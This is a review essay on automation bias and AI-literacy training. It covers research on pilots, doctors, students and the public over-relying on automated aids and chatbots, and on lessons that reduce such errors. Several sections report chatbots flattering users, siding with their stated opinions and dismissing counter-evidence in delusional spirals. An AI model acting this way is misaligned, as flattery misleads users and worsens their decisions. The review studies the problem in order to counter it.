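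Much of that loss probably comes from missing information rather than the spread of a false belief. When the bot always flatters, half of naive users become certain of the truth and half become certain of the falsehood, while informed users stay near 50% confidence. Either way, what they tell a friend is uninformative on average, so the friend loses a similar amount. In Konigsberg's simulations of that bot, the loss was 11.4 points with a naive user and 9.8 with an informed one. But the friend of a naive user may hear from someone who is certain and wrong, rather than unsure.

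Outside evidence may also fail to correct a user's false belief if the user takes it back to the chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and found that the chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence when confronted with it. A user who pastes in a skeptical article and asks what is wrong with it gives the chatbot another opportunity to flatter them, even though the article itself is independent.

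## Training professionals to catch a machine's mistakes

The simulated users in the last section could learn about the world only from a chatbot. Pilots, plant operators and doctors can usually check a machine's advice against a gauge, an X-ray or a patient. They also know their field, and their employers often pay for training. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied why such people still accept a machine's mistakes and which kinds of training help.

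Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong recommendation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of those cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs. In an omission error, someone overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a radiologist misses a small tumor that the software failed to mark.

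### How a useful aid makes people miss things

*Automation* describes experiments for NASA in which the psychologist Linda Skitka measured both errors. In one, 80 students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that alerted them when they needed to respond to a gauge or the map. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

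The flights contained 100 events, and the aid failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it, who had to watch the gauges anyway, missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They responded correctly to fewer than half of the 12 events where the aid failed, but more than made up for this on the other 88. Busy people who watch a reliable aid less closely may be dividing their attention sensibly, which is one reason the habit is hard to train away.

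Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and traced the problem to attention. People monitor automated systems too little when they also have manual tasks competing for their attention. In Skitka's simulation, the joystick needed constant attention and the gauges rarely needed any, so it was natural to leave the gauges to the aid. Parasuraman and Manzey found this complacency in experts as well as beginners, and report that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

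On average, the students in Skitka's study thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Although they underrated the aid, they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. A lesson that only lowers people's trust in a machine may therefore not change their habits.

### Telling people about the errors

In her next experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. She told some that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told others that they must. She told a third group that they must check, and also explained automation bias, the two errors it causes, and how to prevent each. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction.

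Students who got the explanation followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by students who were told only that they could check. But the explanation had no significant effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the whole experiment. Neither the word "Verify" nor a second crew member significantly reduced either type of error. The published version of the experiment, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), reports the same pattern.

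Skitka concluded that explaining the errors helped and that ordering people to check did not, but the evidence for that contrast is weaker than it seems. Students who had only the order followed an average of 3.31 wrong instructions, compared with 2.59 for those who had the explanation. Skitka reports this difference as significant. However, scores varied so much within each group that, assuming groups of equal size, a simple comparison gives a *p* of about 0.14, so the order may have helped a little too.

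It makes sense that the explanation reduced only commission errors. A wrong instruction gives people an occasion to check, but when the aid misses something, nothing on the screen prompts them to. They can avoid omission errors only by monitoring the gauges all the time, which students who were also operating a joystick could hardly do, however well they understood the danger.

Making professionals accountable for their performance didn't work much better. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried this with some of the professional pilots in a simulated flight study, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but that may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments. The pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signals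 that had never appeared, so professionals' own reports of whether they checked are unreliable.

### Letting people meet the errors

Seeing a machine fail affects people differently from hearing that it can fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated assistant sounded an alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the assistant could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, it worked perfectly during training. For the others, it missed two of ten faults, and an experimenter gave them feedback after each practice session to make sure they noticed.

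In the test that followed, the assistant caught the first nine faults and missed the tenth. Among students who had only been warned about failures, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. Three faults later, the assistant missed another, and this time the two groups had similar miss rates (22% and 18%). Experiencing one failure during the test had apparently prepared the warned students better than the warning had. In a real control room, missing that first fault could have serious consequences.

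Seeing missed alarms in training did not prevent commission errors. When the assistant gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. The students who had seen missed alarms had learned that the alarm could fail, but they hadn't applied this to the diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment with the opposite training, in which the assistant gave students false diagnoses. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm.

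Checking doesn't guarantee catching the mistake, either. Most of the students who accepted the false diagnosis had skipped some of the relevant readings, but about a fifth (three or four people) had called up all the readings they needed to refute it and still ordered the wrong repair.

| What people received | Experiment | Commission errors | Omission errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to check every instruction | Skitka | No clear change | No significant change |
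| The word "Verify" on the screen | Skitka | No significant change | No significant change |
| A second crew member | Skitka | No significant change | No significant change |
| An explanation of both errors | Skitka | Fell by about a third | No significant change |
| Accountability for performance | Mosier and colleagues | No significant change | No significant change |
| Missed alarms during practice | Bahner and colleagues | No change | 18% instead of 80% at the first missed alarm |

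Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions." That is right if "prevented" means eliminated, but training can still usefully reduce errors. A short explanation cut commission errors by a third, and practice with missed alarms cut omission errors by much more. Each lesson reduced only one type of error, so a program that aims to reduce both has to train for both.

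### Trained doctors with a flawed chatbot

A language model can give a doctor a diagnosis, the evidence for it and the next steps all at once. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a trial of whether doctors with AI training can tell when such advice is wrong. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, and all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

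Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which describes the planted errors as clinically significant.

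Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

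These averages understate the effect of the planted errors, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If those physicians did as well as the first group on the sound cases, and the cases were equally hard, their top diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. So wrong advice made the physicians much less accurate, but they still got most of those cases right.

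The trial doesn't show whether the course helped because, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done much worse with the flawed advice, or just as badly. The trial does show that doctors remain vulnerable after 20 hours of training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial with 60 participants, also trained everyone, so it can't isolate the effect of training either.

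The trial also had no group without ChatGPT. Anyone who gives weight to advice that is usually good, even a perfect reasoner, will do worse when it is bad. Part of the 14 points therefore comes from reasonable use of advice, and the trial can't separate that part from over-reliance. A better trial would include trained and untrained physicians, with some in each group receiving sound advice, some flawed advice and some none.

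In a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) added help at the moment of decision. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's advice, which again contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light color rating its advice on each case. The color was based on the average of results from three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

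The traffic light could flag the specific recommendations that deserved suspicion, which no course can do in advance. It works like a second opinion, so it would fail wherever the other models make the same mistake.

### What experience adds

Years of practice might be enough even if 20 hours of training aren't. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

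| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct rating when the suggestion was wrong, but experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. Good training should likewise help people resist bad advice without losing the benefit of good advice. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's failings, by contrast, mainly rejected more of its right answers.

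Even so, the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Sánchez cautions that the figures can't predict errors in real clinics, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use and no patient depended on the ratings.

Professionals also make omission errors with medical AI. Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result resembles what happened to Skitka's students when their aid failed to announce an event.

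In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A course on how language models work may therefore miss part of the problem, which is how people weigh advice when they are unsure.

Using AI may also weaken the skill that lets professionals catch its errors. Before four Polish endoscopy centers introduced AI for routine use, experienced doctors there found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterward, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. This was a before-and-after comparison over a few months, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the decline.

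### From alarms to chatbots

Skitka's students could check each instruction by glancing at a gauge that was always right, but they still followed most of the wrong instructions. A chatbot's answer is usually much harder to check. Sánchez contrasts screening software, which marks a spot that a doctor can look at again, with a language model, which gives a conclusion in fluent prose. Checking that conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. Sánchez hypothesizes that this difference explains why AI has helped doctors find cancers and polyps but didn't clearly help them reason through complex cases.

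A chatbot's explanations can make its mistakes harder to catch. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 article on medical education, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes they increase trust in wrong recommendations. A chatbot may support a wrong diagnosis with a list of symptoms that fit it, whereas a false alarm comes with no explanation that could persuade an operator.

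Omission errors are easy to overlook in a conversation. A nurse might ask a chatbot for the usual dose of a drug and get the right figure, but no warning that patients with kidney disease need less. Checking each sentence would not reveal the omission, because every sentence is true. To catch it, she has to know, or ask herself, what a complete answer would contain. Lessons that tell people to check a chatbot's claims therefore train them mainly against commission errors, the only kind that Skitka's explanation reduced. Some interfaces use cognitive forcing, such as making people record their own answer first, so that they have something to compare with the chatbot's.

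The largest obstacle is probably a lack of feedback. Bahner's students learned from failures because an experimenter made sure they noticed them. At work, a system can fail for a long time without anyone noticing. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then evaluated it on more than 38,000 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Sánchez notes that clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't judge its overall performance.

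Chatbot users get even less feedback, since much of the advice they ask for is never tested. Someone who turns down a job on a chatbot's advice won't find out how the job would have gone. The errors she does discover tend to be obvious, so after long use she may come to believe that she is good at spotting errors.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students in the United States an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy hadn't changed, so they had noticed its influence, but they did not appear to tell reliably whether it had helped or harmed them. Every student received the lecture,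 so the study can't show whether it helped. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such lectures with practice cases and a discussion led by teachers, who can point out where the chatbot misled someone.

The process-control experiments suggest how to design that practice. Trainers would plant errors in a chatbot's answers, let people work with the answers, and then show them which errors they missed. Since practice with one kind of failure didn't protect Bahner's students from another, the exercises would need to include both wrong answers and answers that omit something important. Trainers could do this easily with diagnoses, contracts or computer code, where they know the right answer. Flattery would be harder to plant, because trainers may not be able to show that a chatbot was wrong to take a trainee's side in a quarrel, for example.

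## Teaching students and the public to question and check a chatbot

Schools and public health agencies usually have between a few minutes and a few hours to prepare people for whatever they might ask a chatbot, whereas a hospital can build its training around the cases its doctors will see. Lessons for students and the public can explain how a chatbot works, when to doubt it, and what to do next, such as rephrasing a request or asking a follow-up question. Many lessons combine these topics, but researchers have tested enough different combinations to compare them roughly.

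### Explaining how a chatbot works

People who know that a chatbot writes by predicting likely words should be less surprised when a fluent answer is wrong. LLMimic, the tutorial in which people play the role of a language model being trained, relies on this idea. So does part of the text that led Estonian students to reject more of ChatGPT's correct answers.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) tested such an explanation against two other descriptions of language models. They made three videos, each under five minutes long. The "machine" video explained how a model predicts the next word, the "tool" video covered uses such as summarizing and brainstorming, and the "companion" video suggested that models could be social partners.

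In the second of their two experiments, 604 Americans with little technical background watched one of the videos or none. They also answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers and a reply from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's replies contained a contradiction. Half of these contradictory replies were wrong, as were half of the consistent ones. In one contradictory reply, Theta said that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there was completely banned.

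The videos had no detectable effect on overall reliance. People gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. But the machine video made people more alert to contradictions. Those who watched it agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory replies, compared with 62% for participants overall. They accepted the consistent replies about as readily as everyone else, so the explanation hadn't made them more suspicious in general.

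It didn't help them find the right answer, either. In this experiment, right replies contradicted themselves as often as wrong ones, so noticing a contradiction didn't help people tell which replies were right, although it probably does in ordinary use. Knowing that a chatbot predicts words also doesn't give people the facts they need to check its replies, such as whether diving at Port Royal is legal. Participants agreed with 80% of Theta's wrong replies and 71% of its right ones. That difference was not statistically significant, and Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have started out with mistaken beliefs about the topics.

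In the first experiment, with 470 people, those who saw the machine video felt more confident that they could get language models to do what they wanted than those who saw no video (5.15 versus 4.70 out of 7). They probably hadn't become any better at it, because the video explained how models work, not how to use them. The companion video made people more inclined to attribute mental capacities, such as having intentions, to language models, but in the second experiment it didn't make them rely on Theta more. However, Theta answered only factual questions, and people who think of a chatbot as a companion might still give more weight to its opinion about a family quarrel.

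Research on literacy and reliance began before chatbots became popular. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites Chiang and Yin's *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022) for the finding that AI literacy affects people's trust and reliance. Such an effect does not necessarily mean that people rely on AI more wisely.

### Teaching people when to doubt it

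A lesson can tell people which uses of a chatbot are risky without explaining how the technology works. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* The participants were Australian adults who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and had no university education. Six members of the public helped design the materials. The researchers randomly assigned 619 people to three groups and analyzed results from 592. One group watched an animation lasting 3 minutes and 40 seconds, another looked at seven images with the same content, and the control group saw a government infographic on healthy eating.

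Participants then rated how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT different health questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try). Lower-risk questions were about general knowledge, such as "What is gout?" Higher-risk questions would normally need a clinician, such as whether an uncle with gout should take corticosteroids.

| | Animation | Images | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1 to 5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
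| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Trust in ChatGPT afterward (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.70 | 3.14 |

The animation lowered people's intention to ask higher-risk questions by about 0.7 standard deviations and the images by about 0.4, both sizable effects for such short lessons. Their intention to ask lower-risk questions didn't change. Judging by how widely the answers varied, the animation could have lowered it by about a tenth of a point at most. Trust in ChatGPT fell, but people applied their doubts only where the lesson had told them to, so a drop in trust doesn't always mean people have become suspicious of everything.

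The animation may have worked better than the images because people spent more time on it. They had to stay on the page for the whole video, whereas those who got the images could move on after a minute.

The main weakness is that Ayre and colleagues measured intentions, right after the lesson. A person who has just watched a video about the risks of asking ChatGPT for a diagnosis knows which answer looks sensible. She may still ask ChatGPT when she has a rash and can't reach a doctor. The researchers also didn't ask what people would do instead. Avoiding the chatbot is an improvement if they call a nurse, but not if they ignore the symptom.

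The lesson also teaches people to sort questions by risk rather than answers by accuracy. If ChatGPT makes a mistake about what gout is, a person who has learned that such questions are low-risk has no particular reason to notice. The risk categories can also go out of date. The materials reflect what ChatGPT could do between November 2023 and May 2024, and Ayre and colleagues note that it has since gained the ability to draw on real sources. Once a chatbot can interpret a blood test reliably, a lesson that discourages people from asking about one leads to under-reliance.

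### Teaching people what to do next

The shortest lesson of this kind is a disclaimer, such as the one Bo and colleagues added to GPT-4o's advice, which told people to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem." It helped with law school admission questions, but not clearly with estimating the number of beans in a jar. The researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so they could verify the advice only by rereading the question and thinking again. This may explain the difference between the tasks, because rereading can expose a flaw in a logical argument but thinking longer about a photo of a jar doesn't show how many beans are hidden in the middle.

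The reminder also affected people's confidence afterward. Across all versions of the advice, people's confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected it. But with the reminder, people who switched to the AI's answer on the admission questions gained less confidence when that answer was wrong than when it was right (*p* = 0.04). None of the other versions had this effect. Some people apparently sensed that their answer might be wrong, even though they had followed the bad advice.

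In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave a two-hour workshop to pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The workshop first covered how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. The pupils then discussed common problems in chatbot answers and practiced in small groups. They predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or continued the conversation.

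Two days later, these pupils and a control group each had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Three of the six prompts left out important information, and nobody told the pupils this. For instance, pupils might have to explain why a full glass bottle cracks in the freezer, while the suggested prompt was only about what happens to water in the cold. The problems were on paper so that pupils couldn't paste them into the chatbot.

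| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score on the problems, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The largest difference was in follow-up questions (*d* = 0.80). Workshop pupils who had accepted a poor prompt were twice as likely to ask one. They also distinguished more sharply between answers to complete and incomplete prompts when judging whether an answer was correct.

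It's less clear that the workshop taught pupils to recognize a poor prompt. They accepted fewer incomplete prompts than the control group and did not differ significantly from it on complete prompts, but the difference between these two effects was not significant (*p* = 0.23). Their sensitivity, measured by the signal-detection statistic *d′*, was 0.53 compared with 0.28 in the control group, but this difference was not significant either. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly made pupils more likely to act on the problems they noticed.

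The results for complete prompts support this. When control pupils replaced a complete prompt with their own wording, their answers were about 4 points out of 20 worse than when they kept it. Workshop pupils' answers were no worse when they did this. A lesson that only encouraged pupils to distrust the suggested wording could have made their work worse, because they also need to know what a good prompt contains.

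Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to their timetables rather than at random, so the groups may have differed in science ability or in their teachers from the start. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, and 19 others who didn't finish all six problems. Their analysis accounted for each pupil solving several problems, but not for similarities between pupils in the same class, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

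The small gain in scores is the most fragile result. It was significant on the rank-based test the researchers used (*p* = 0.04), but simply comparing the two averages gives *p* ≈ 0.10. An ordinary difference between classes is less likely to explain the gap in follow-up questions, because that gap is large.

How much pupils said they knew about AI, and how well they said they monitored their own thinking, did not predict their scores, whether they rejected poor prompts, or whether they asked follow-up questions. Results like these would not have shown up in a questionnaire.

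The workshop left out skills that matter for persuasion and flattery, such as recognizing flattery, checking facts in outside sources and deciding when not to use AI at all. A follow-up question helps when an answer is incomplete, but if a chatbot's first answer favored the user's side in a quarrel, its next answer may too.

### Asking without giving an opinion

A user can also make flattery less likely by changing how she asks. This has an advantage over warning labels, because she doesn't need to recognize flattery when she sees it. Consider the same request phrased in two ways:

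- **As a conviction:** "I'm convinced it was fair to ask my roommate to move out after she paid the rent late twice."
- **As a question:** "Is it fair to ask a roommate to move out after two late rent payments?"

Both contain the same facts, but the question doesn't reveal what the user thinks or which of the two roommates she is.

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) measured how much such wording affects flattery. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions with no settled answer, on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and had an AI turn each one into ten other versions that made or denied the same claim with different degrees of certainty. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version ten times, and two AI graders scored the answers for flattery from 0 to 15.

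Questions drew almost no flattery, and assertions drew markedly more. Among assertions, flattery was lowest for plain statements, higher for those with "I believe", and highest for those with "I am convinced". Dubois and colleagues reported a gap of 24 percentage points between questions and assertions, which would be 3.6 points on a 15-point scale. That is hard to reconcile with a median score of only 1, since ten of every eleven prompts were assertions. The direction of the effect is clear, but most answers contained little flattery by this measure.

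The researchers also compared ways of reducing flattery when a user does make an assertion. In their statistical model, telling the chatbot to respond "without being sycophantic" cut the odds of a higher flattery score by about 46%. Telling it to restate the message as a question before answering cut them by about 62%, and having a separate model do the restating cut them by about 81%. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" cut them by only about 21%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a plain-language summary of the research, advises people to ask "Is X true?" instead of saying they believe X.

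The alternative, asking a chatbot not to flatter, is less dependable. In *SWAY* (2026), the instruction "Do not be sycophantic" left flattery unchanged or increased it in some models. Having the model consider both possible assumptions before answering brought flattery close to zero in most of the models. Perhaps this works better because it gives the model a procedure to follow rather than only a fault to avoid.

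Asking a chatbot what it thinks isn't enough to prevent sycophancy if the user gives an opinion first. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 models about 42,000 factual questions with definite answers. In some versions, the user first suggested an answer using one of 21 wordings. Nearly all of these wordings included the question "What do you think the answer is?", yet a wrong suggestion lowered every model's accuracy.

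The most harmful wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this cut average accuracy from about 57% to 28%. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert in the field cut accuracy by 16 points. Suggestions did least harm when users said they were "not very sure." Claiming expertise or pressuring the model, for example by asking it not to let the user down, made little difference. So someone who has to mention her own guess would do well to say she is unsure.

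Correct suggestions raised every model's accuracy, so a user who leaves out a correct guess loses that benefit. But she already has the guess, and if she wants to know whether it's right, the chatbot's answer to a prompt that omits it is stronger evidence than an answer that would have shifted toward any guess she made. An informed user in the mathematical model of flattery should discount agreement for the same reason.

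These experiments tested chatbots' answers without human users, so they can't show that better phrasing leads to better decisions. Dubois and colleagues looked only at single exchanges, but people tend to reveal what they think eventually in a long conversation. GPT-4o was considerably more flattering than the two newer models, so phrasing may matter less as models improve. Even a neutral question contains only the facts the user chose to include. If the roommate paid late because she had lost her job, the chatbot can't take that into account unless someone mentions it.

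### What happened when people learned to prompt against flattery

Koyuturk and colleagues tested similar advice on 60 adults with little experience of chatbots. In each of four imaginary survival emergencies, participants ranked items by importance on their own, discussed the problem with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking. They completed two emergencies before a lesson and two after it.

Everyone watched a short video on AI literacy that mentioned flattery. Then 28 people learned five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned more about how chatbots agree with users and five strategies against it, including leaving personal assumptions out of prompts, asking for criticism, and asking for evidence.

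Compared with the general lesson, the lesson on flattery lowered by 74% the odds that GPT-4o would repeat a user's mistaken item at the same position in the ranking (odds ratio 0.26, confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But it didn't detectably reduce how often GPT-4o included the user's mistaken items somewhere in its advice, and the final rankings didn't become significantly more accurate. Users' final rankings tended to be worse when GPT-4o carried over more of their mistakes.

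Even the positive result is uncertain. A related measure compared GPT-4o's ordering of the mistaken items with the user's. At the start, the two orderings matched more closely in the group that learned about flattery than in the other group, so some of the later fall in copying could be a return to normal. Both groups had also heard about flattery in the first video, so the experiment compares two lessons and can't show what either achieves compared with no lesson.

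The result may have been weak partly because people had already ranked the items when they opened the chat. To leave their assumptions out, they would have had to discuss the problem without mentioning the ranking they had just made. Koyuturk and colleagues haven't yet reported how many people used each strategy. They point out that a language model tends to reuse whatever is already in the conversation, even when it has no tendency to please. If that is the cause, asking for criticism won't remove a mistaken item from the conversation, but starting a new chat without it might.

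### Which content has the best support

Lessons that teach people what to do next have the best support overall. The French workshop roughly doubled the rate at which pupils followed up on a poor start, and they applied what they had learned to problems they hadn't practiced. The most promising advice for countering flattery is to ask a question without giving one's opinion. There is strong evidence that this changes a chatbot's answers, but little evidence so far that people can learn to do it and make better decisions as a result.

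Lessons on when to doubt a chatbot come next. The Australian trial, which was larger than the French study and properly randomized, showed that people can limit their doubts to particular uses. If a similar trial recorded what people asked a chatbot over the following month, and whether they saw a doctor instead, the case for these lessons could become the stronger one.

The evidence is weakest for teaching people only how chatbots work. The machine video made people more alert to contradictions but didn't reduce their overall reliance on the chatbot. An explanation may still help people remember why they should rephrase a request or ask again, but the workshop combined all three kinds of content, so its results can't show how much the explanation contributed. Researchers could find out by giving some classes the full two hours and others only the practice.

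## Whether lessons last and carry over: misinformation and phishing training

Most trials of AI literacy lessons measure the results within minutes, and the French workshop was unusual in waiting two days. A lesson is of little use if people forget it within a month, or remember it only when a researcher asks. Researchers have tested for both problems in two older kinds of training. One teaches people to recognize online misinformation, and the other teaches employees to avoid phishing, meaning emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Researchers have retested people weeks or months later, and have tried out lessons on people who were watching YouTube or reading their work email.

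### How inoculation is supposed to work

In the early 1960s, McGuire had people read weak arguments against something they believed. When they later faced a strong attack on the belief, they held on to it better than people who had read only arguments in its favor or nothing at all, as Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*. Someone who has only heard that brushing her teeth is good for her has never needed to defend the idea, so she may be unprepared for a clever article against it.

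The theory has two main parts. A sense of threat makes people want to defend a belief they had taken for granted, and seeing weak attacks refuted gives them replies to use later. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes a study that used both. The researchers warned people that some political actors try to mislead the public about climate change, then gave them facts and arguments against the misinformation before they saw it.

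That lesson prepares people for one claim. Newer lessons teach people about manipulation techniques, so that they can also resist claims nobody has made yet. In the game *Bad News*, players practice six techniques, including impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling, to try to win followers on an imitation of Twitter. The videos, which involve no practice, warn viewers about a technique, explain what is wrong with it and show a harmless example, such as an incoherent argument from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

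### Field tests on YouTube and Instagram

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, first tested five videos online with 5,416 Americans. After watching a video, people rated ten posts, about half of which used the technique it had explained. The videos made people better at recognizing the technique, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. People improved less at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones (0.10 to 0.32) and at choosing which posts they would share (0.10 to 0.22).

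The researchers then ran two of the videos as YouTube ads, and about 967,000 people watched one for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some of these viewers saw a headline and chose from four descriptions of it. One headline claimed that caffeine either keeps you awake for four hours or does nothing. Viewers recognized the technique about 5% more often than similar users who had not seen a video (11,432 answers from viewers, 11,200 from the others).

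van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, put the YouTube gain at 5% to 10%. The lower end is closer to the average. The original paper's overall effect size (*h* = 0.09) can't correspond to more than about 4.5 percentage points, and it narrowly missed the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. Still, each view cost only about five cents, so even a small gain could be worth having.

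It's less clear whether viewers' judgment improved. Every headline in the YouTube test was manipulative, so a viewer who had started to see manipulation everywhere would have scored better too. Viewers could also skip the ad, and those who kept watching may have been more interested in the subject from the start.

The newer campaign, on Instagram, had a much larger effect. Van der Linden and colleagues showed a 19-second ad about emotional manipulation to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. They later gave people who had watched at least half of the ad, and a control group, a poll with one headline and two possible answers. Among the viewers, 60% answered correctly, compared with 38% of the control group, a gap of 21 percentage points. Five months later, the gap was 22 points.

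The two groups may not be comparable, because only about an eighth of the users who saw the ad watched half of it, and fewer than 1% of those polled in either group answered the first poll. People who choose to watch an ad about manipulation may already be better at spotting it, and that difference wouldn't fade in five months. The control group also scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so the question may have confused people. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge the self-selection, and they don't know whether any of the same people answered both polls. The campaign shows that a lesson can reach many people cheaply, but it is weak evidence that the lesson lasts.

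### Tips for reading the news

Media-literacy lessons teach more general habits, such as checking who published a story. Guess and colleagues (2020) tested a list of such tips, based on a Facebook campaign, in the United States and India. The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5% in a representative American sample and by 17.5% among highly educated Indians recruited online. Several weeks later, the gain was still measurable in the United States but not in India. The tips had no detectable effect in a largely rural part of northern India, where far fewer people used social media.

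A meta-analysis by Huang, Jia and Yu (2024) found that media-literacy lessons made people more resilient to misinformation, with an average *d* of 0.60. That is larger than most effects of AI-literacy training so far. But the average may include trials that measured only how often people rejected false stories, and people who had simply become more distrustful of all stories would also reject more false ones.

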